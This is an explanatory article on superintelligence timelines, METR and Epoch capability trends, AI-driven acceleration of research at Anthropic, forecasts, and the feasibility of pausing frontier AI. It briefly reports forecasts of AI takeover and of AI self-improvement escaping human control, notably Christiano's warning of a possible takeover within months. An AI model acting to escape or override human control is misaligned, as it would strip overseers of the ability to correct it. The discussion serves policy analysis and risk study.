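# "We are not there yet": superintelligence timelines and whether a pause on frontier AI is a credible response

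## What does "we are not there yet" claim, and what would a pause stop?

Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than the best humans at all cognitive tasks. A few companies, most of them American, are working towards it. Scientists, legislators and some of the companies' staff disagree about whether to stop them, slow them down or let them continue. Much of the disagreement is about timing. A halt today will seem premature to someone who expects superintelligence around 2050, while people who expect it next year may doubt that anyone could arrange a halt quickly enough.

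The words "We are not there yet" come from *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published on June 4, 2026. "There" refers to full recursive self-improvement, not superintelligence. At that stage, an AI system could design and develop its own successor without humans. The report says this stage is "not inevitable", and that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traced the sudden spread of the term "recursive self-improvement" on social media to the report.

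Favaro and Clark's "not yet" rested on a distinction between two parts of building a model, engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure) and research (deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean). By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. It could also match or beat skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else had specified, but it remained much weaker at choosing what to work on. In one of their cases, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not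 carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

These are Anthropic's figures about its own product. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted that the report appeared days after the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and quoted the computer scientist Mark Riedl on a "hype train". This commercial motive is a stronger reason to discount the achievements Anthropic reports than the shortcomings it admits.

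The phrase already looks dated, though nobody at Anthropic has withdrawn it. In October, writing in *Import AI 477* (2026), Clark thought it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology that people can no longer follow. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated that AI could not yet build its successors unaided but said that it might be able to in the near future. The same day, Britain's prime minister cited a letter from the country's AI Security Institute saying that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute said it was highly uncertain where this leads.

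Other terms in the debate have less fixed meanings than they seem to. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across all cognitive work, but *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, explained it as AI "more capable than humans", which is closer to superintelligence. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached, so today's frontier models will soon lose that status as developers release more capable ones.

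Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, try to avoid confusion by using two narrower milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which can take over all parts of AI research. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which surpasses the best human experts in every domain of cognitive work. The first could exist well before the second. Yet *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter essay of November 2026, used "superintelligence" for both, so a forecast of superintelligence in 2027 can refer to either milestone.

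### Two claims and three conclusions

People who say "not yet" in an argument about a pause tend to claim both that superhuman AI is still some way off and that governments and companies have enough time to act before it arrives. Whether the second claim holds depends on how long that action takes. Anthropic's own report affirms the first claim and doubts the second. Favaro and Clark observed that inspection regimes like the one under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the American–Soviet agreement that abolished a class of missiles, took decades to build, and wrote, "We don't have that long."

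A person can also hold the second claim without relying on the first. In an August 2026 letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that AI had already reached a critical threshold and that "It is not too late to avoid disaster". The newsletter essay *The Pacing of the Frontier* reprinted his text.

People draw three different conclusions from these claims. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, thinks no pause is needed. "I don't really see the cause for concern," he told Scientific American. He saw a helpful technology in AI-written code, but no "great leap". He also called a slowdown "literally impossible", because Elon Musk would never agree to one, let alone China. That is a separate objection, which many people who are very worried about AI share.

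In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing.

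Anthropic takes the remaining view, which is to build the means to pause and use them later. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and expected Anthropic to use it if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Amodei has since sounded less favorable. In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. Yet in the same essay he asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of dangerous systems, as The Business Times reported in *'Beyond our control'*. The two positions are consistent if he distinguishes an order against one dangerous model from a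 pause across the whole field, as he appears to.

### How a frontier model comes about

"Stop AI development" could refer to any of several activities. In outline, a developer goes through these steps:

1. Pre-training. The developer gathers an enormous body of text and other data. Thousands of chips then adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, until it predicts well what comes next in the data.
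2. Reinforcement learning, a large part of what the industry calls post-training. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or proving a theorem. A grader scores the attempts, and the training process shifts the weights towards whatever scored well.
3. Testing and deployment. The developer checks the model for abilities and dangers, usually puts it to work inside the company first, and later releases it to customers.
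4. Use in research. Staff set the finished model to work on its successor.

The last step creates the feedback loop that worries people. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, listed the work that companies are close to automating at this step: pre-training, post-training, creating practice tasks and data, running evaluations, designing algorithms and more. He also thought the newest abilities came mostly from longer post-training on older chip clusters. If he is right, a rule that stopped only new pre-training runs would not affect a main source of progress.

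In autumn 2026, Anthropic delayed each of these steps except reinforcement learning. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, paused the general release of new ones, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended that legislation set a wait of 60 to 90 days.

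In Lifland's modelling, the effect of a delay depends more on which step is delayed than on how long the delay lasts. He estimated that the six-week delay to pre-training would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every incremental improvement (which he said was a generous assumption), would put off the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. All these estimates are highly uncertain, and Lifland suspected that his model somewhat understated the effect of the pre-training delay. Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial",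 but he was referring to Anthropic's position in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Very few proposals would affect the AI that people already use. Rodriguez (2026) pointed out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would still work as they do today. Even Ralston (2026), who urged developers in *Stop!* to halt immediately, left room for specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

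### Halt, pause, pacing, prohibition

A halt is an immediate stop, of any length, to a defined kind of AI development. A pause is a halt meant to end on a set date or when some condition is met. The 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In 2026, OpenAI paused its training of Astra for a little over two weeks.

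Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Amodei (2026) wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Both sides use cars to explain the difference. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt on a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 does not help much if nobody knows where the edge is, and after reading about the 14 days he changed the 50 to 85. Eth's comparison assumes that the present speed is survivable, while Häggström's does not.

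A prohibition is a legal ban on building superintelligence, either permanent or until stated conditions are met. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, asked governments for one in September 2026 in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, and argued against waiting for another warning shot. Hunt (2026), in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, described a ban that would last until scientists agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, used "moratorium", "prohibition" and "pause" in the same article, and the terms are hard to tell apart when a ban has conditions like these. A prohibition differs more clearly from a pause in its target, which is a kind of system rather than an activity. The two are compatible, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress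 both to pause advanced AI development and to ban superintelligence, in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

OpenAI's position doesn't fit any of the four words well, because it would cap capability while letting work continue below the cap. In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, November 30), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

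### What would make a pause credible

A pause is a credible response to the danger if it could start in time, someone could carry it out, others could check it, the parties would keep to it, and keeping to it would lower the risk.

To come in time, a pause must take hold before the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point may pass before anyone can see a superintelligence. *Quickly, There's No Time* rated reaching it in 2027 a realistic, though unlikely, possibility.

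Carrying out a pause requires someone with the authority to stop particular people from using particular chips for particular purposes. Favaro and Clark also asked for details of what triggers the pause, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. They were more pessimistic about checking compliance, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and the equipment has many innocent uses. Even detecting a breach, which they treated as a lower standard than verifying full compliance, is harder for AI than for other technologies.

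A pause is harder to keep when compliance is poorly checked, because anyone who secretly continues could take the lead. Several leaders have offered to stop if the others do. According to Hunt, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed. Anthropic's offer in June was also conditional on others stopping. Even if all these offers are sincere, everyone may wait for someone else to stop first.

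Even if every participant kept to a pause, it could do harm by letting less cautious developers outside it catch up. It could also waste the extra time. Amodei complained that nobody could say what the extra months in the 2023 proposal were for, because the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now thinks that even "an extra year or two" spent on making models safe could greatly reduce the risk.

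Different kinds of pause do better on different tests. A single company can stop immediately, without a treaty, but according to Anthropic that would mostly change who leads. An agreement across several countries would do far more if it held, but it is much harder to get. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) argued that Anthropic was right to raise the alarm but too optimistic about the barriers. He pointed out that the company's discussion of how to manage the transition never uses the word "China".

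## How close do measurements and forecasts put superhuman AI?

Whether a pause can come in time depends on how far away superhuman AI is, which nobody can measure directly. Researchers instead measure what current models can do and how fast that is changing, then extend the trend. Forecasters have relied most on a trend from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models.

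### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a stated success rate. To measure it, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter tasks, then gave AI models the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR reported that models at the time almost always solved tasks that took people under four minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours.

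For each model, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to these results. If a person needs time t to complete a task, the model's estimated chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(b·log t − a)), where a reflects how capable the model is and b reflects how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the estimated chance of success is 50%, where log t = a/b. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

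A horizon of 12 hours means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length from METR's collection. It doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for 12 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria for success.

METR's values have grown very fast. The newsletter Understanding AI traced them from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The value for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier.

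Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January with more tasks and found a faster trend than before. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months respectively in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Starting from 12 hours, a year of doubling every seven months leads to tasks of about one working week, while a year of doubling every four months leads to tasks of nearly two and a half working weeks.

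METR can no longer measure this growth well with its original tasks. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time is beyond the longest tasks, so the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the model's results.

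*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, was METR's attempt to catch up. It added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures matter because choosing what to study is the part of research that Anthropic's staff still mostly did themselves in the spring.

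*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size moves a forecast by only about five months. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

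William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026). He found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That easier range covers most of the rise in time horizons from GPT-4 to o1, but it can't explain the growth since.

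A more serious doubt is whether the trend holds outside the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google and found that AI managed much shorter tasks in the companies' real work. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The comparison used little or no data from Anthropic, which is the source of the strongest evidence for rapid acceleration but had not released anything as detailed.

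### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so it can compare models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

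In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted withheld data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The public record therefore shows a step up in 2024 and a fairly steady pace afterwards. It can't be used to date superintelligence, because nobody knows what index score would correspond to it. The record may also omit a company's strongest model for months if the company uses it internally before releasing it.

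### How much does AI speed up AI research?

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The estimate also doesn't measure how much faster the research became. A company could hand over a quarter of the work to AI and gain little speed if the remaining three quarters still limited the pace.

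METR studied how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use between August 12 and October 29. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that the data covered three models Anthropic had trained since the summer but not released.

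*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved came to believe Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Almost all of the comparison period came after the step up that Epoch reported, so if METR is right, this is a further acceleration.

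The public part of the estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

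METR then guessed that AI causes "perhaps ≈80%" of the present acceleration. It was confident that training compute, another possible explanation, had not started growing faster, but it thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

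Staff estimates of their own productivity are less useful. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had put little effort into them and because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

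Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, or much of the rest. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. METR also depends on companies for access, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could reduce that access. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

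METR's judgment still deserves some weight, since its staff saw the missing evidence and many of them had not expected this result. But METR said it might be wrong, because AECI consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the visit.

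### Had Anthropic already reached a factor of two?

Anthropic's published figures were lower than METR's because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document released with a model), Anthropic found no sustained doubling caused by AI. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, put it at 1.7.

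The claims "no doubling" and "about twice as fast" are closer than they sound. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

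Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for faster AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. When Anthropic filed to sell shares, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. The confidence interval from the benchmark data runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data cannot establish whether Anthropic has reached the twofold threshold.

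Cotra also explained why doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling the researchers' speed:

1. Capability grows through more computing and through better algorithms. If the growth of computing stays the same, algorithms must provide all the acceleration. Suppose they supplied half of the earlier growth. They must then improve three times as fast to double the total, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds.
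2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labor and from computing for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally, so that progress rises only with the square root of labor. Allowing for uncertainty, she took the improvement in algorithms as two- to threefold, which requires four to nine times the labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the pace after several months, she estimated, AI would have to multiply labor by perhaps ten.

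Her result is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but this only weakly confirms it because METR gave the polls little credence. Her answer also depends heavily on the square root. If labor matters more than computing for experiments, a smaller researcher speed-up would be enough.

### What the forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount.

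They reached this date in several ways. A straight-line extension of recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's measure of how much work AI leads gives late 2027, and the staff's reported productivity gains give mid-2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of those reach a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. That midpoint is later if the histories must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

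The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they rely so heavily on figures from one company. The forecasters called METR's report the biggest single source of their update. If the true acceleration is closer to 1.3, which would not surprise METR, much of the reason for moving the date disappears.

Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, gave three days of talks in November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that he saw "a reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, summarised Christiano's view as a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, which is why Christiano wants a pause. These forecasts are about what AI might do, so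 they don't directly give a date for superintelligence. Mother Jones called the forecast of a government overthrow by May an outlier, and reported that even people who fear extreme risks from AI mostly expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. The Metaculus website collects predictions from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events). AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports their answers.

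| Who, and when | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
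| Christiano, November 2026 | Mass-casualty disaster or overthrow of the government | "A reasonable chance" within six months | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| FRI, April–May 2026 | AGI: AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
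| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines could fully take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 | No major disruption to science |

Some of this spread comes from differences between the questions. Metaculus' two dates are four years apart, and the question with the later date requires a machine that can also assemble a model car. In the AI Impacts survey, the date when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people is 69 years before the date when they can take over every occupation, although the first ability ought to imply the second. Wording alone can apparently move researchers' answers by decades, so their exact years don't deserve much trust.

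The AI Futures Project and FRI's panel disagree about how fast AI will improve, and their different definitions don't explain the gap. The AI Futures Project's milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, has to beat the best people in every domain, while FRI's AGI only has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile. FRI's milestone should therefore come first, yet its panel put it about two decades later. The panel's date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts' median probability of that was 80%, so a median that included the possibility of no arrival this century would fall after 2050, making the gap even larger.

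Some of the disagreement may come from timing. FRI questioned its panel roughly six months before METR's report, and the AI Impacts survey is three years old. But even people who follow the new evidence closely don't all agree. Mowshowitz had read METR's report and the AI Futures Project's update, and still put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He worried that some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility.

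### How earlier forecasts fared

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In December 2025 the group replaced the models behind the scenario. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

But in April 2026, Kokotajlo brought his median forecast for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, after METR's trends sped up and Claude Opus 4.6 performed impressively. The group's timelines shortened slightly again in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also acknowledged a basic weakness of forecasting from time horizons, which is that nobody knows what horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

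Less than three months later, METR's report contradicted their model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group had lengthened its forecasts in December because of its estimate of the speed-up, which turned out to be too cautious. It now considers the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Naam looks at how long a task AI can finish in real research and finds that the same scenario was far too optimistic. Both can be right if AI helps researchers greatly but still fails at long projects of its own.

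Other forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote in August 2025 that there had been fairly compelling arguments for horizons of about eight hours by then. GPT-5's horizon was about three hours. Six months later Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz. FRI has acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

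The recent errors have mostly been on the side of caution, which is a reason to take the short forecasts seriously. They are weak grounds for settling on 2027, though, because the median forecast moved three years because of one partly secret report and could move again. On November 5, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed-up in the coming weeks.

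## Why do some researchers think it is still far off?

Most researchers who expect superhuman AI to take decades accept that models are improving quickly. They doubt predictions about what will follow, especially that using AI to build better AI will set off runaway growth. Recent results have made some of their claims out of date, but not the central ones.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. Economists think it depends on how fast the good ideas run out. In the model they usually start from, A is software efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing, and R is research effort. Efficiency grows at the rate

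R^λ × A^(−β)

where λ reflects how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β reflects how much harder each improvement makes the next one to find.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, more efficient software lets the same chips do more research, so R rises in step with A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds 1.

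Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last, so the next two take 7.4 and 9.1 months and progress gradually fizzles out. At r = 1.4, each takes about 0.76 times as long, so the next two take 4.5 and 3.4 months. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would then fit into about two years. In reality something would stop them, but AI might be far beyond human abilities by then.

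Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could take off, imagined an AI that has to write three research papers to double its own efficiency, after which two copies can run on the same chips. The two copies would finish the next doubling sooner than the one did if it took four papers, but later if it took eight. His evidence, from image recognition, suggested that research gets harder just slowly enough for an explosion, but he stressed that the evidence was very noisy.

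The objection Davidson took most seriously was that AI researchers need chips as well as ideas, because they test ideas by training models, which can take weeks or months. If the stock of chips stays fixed and progress rises only with the square root of labor, as Cotra assumes, r is halved. An r of 1.4 would fall to 0.7, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. If every idea needed a fixed amount of computing, extra AI researchers would soon add nothing.

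Davidson replied that a huge workforce would find ways to need fewer experiments. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, stop a run as soon as the answer is clear, and study the results for longer. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need little experimental computing. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he compared the "double digits" of top human researchers who may drive the biggest innovations today with the thousands or millions of copies of an AI that a company could run.

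The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that runaway growth is harder to reach than the economists' models suggest, partly because each new AI model takes time to train before it can help with research. Davidson thought developers could avoid much of this delay by accepting a slightly worse model in return for a shorter training run.

### Has the loop already taken off?

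Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the loop in September. They multiplied three quantities:

1. The return to research, which is r. They put it at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year.
2. The effect of more capable AI on research effort, which they called the hardest to measure.
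3. The effect of software efficiency on capability, which they estimated from how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with computing.

If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates without any growth in chips or staff. Given their values for the first and third factors, that happens when each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for progress to accelerate this way, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

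Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the companies were to a self-sustaining acceleration, using a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. The researchers thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, but even that figure put the strength of the loop at a little under 0.6, and it must be above 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. They also expected the loop to be getting stronger, and did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

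The futurist Ramez Naam was much more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself. One of his reasons was OpenAI's internal data, in which the models succeeded without help on only 86% of real research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Anthropic's figures showed Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none of them autonomously.

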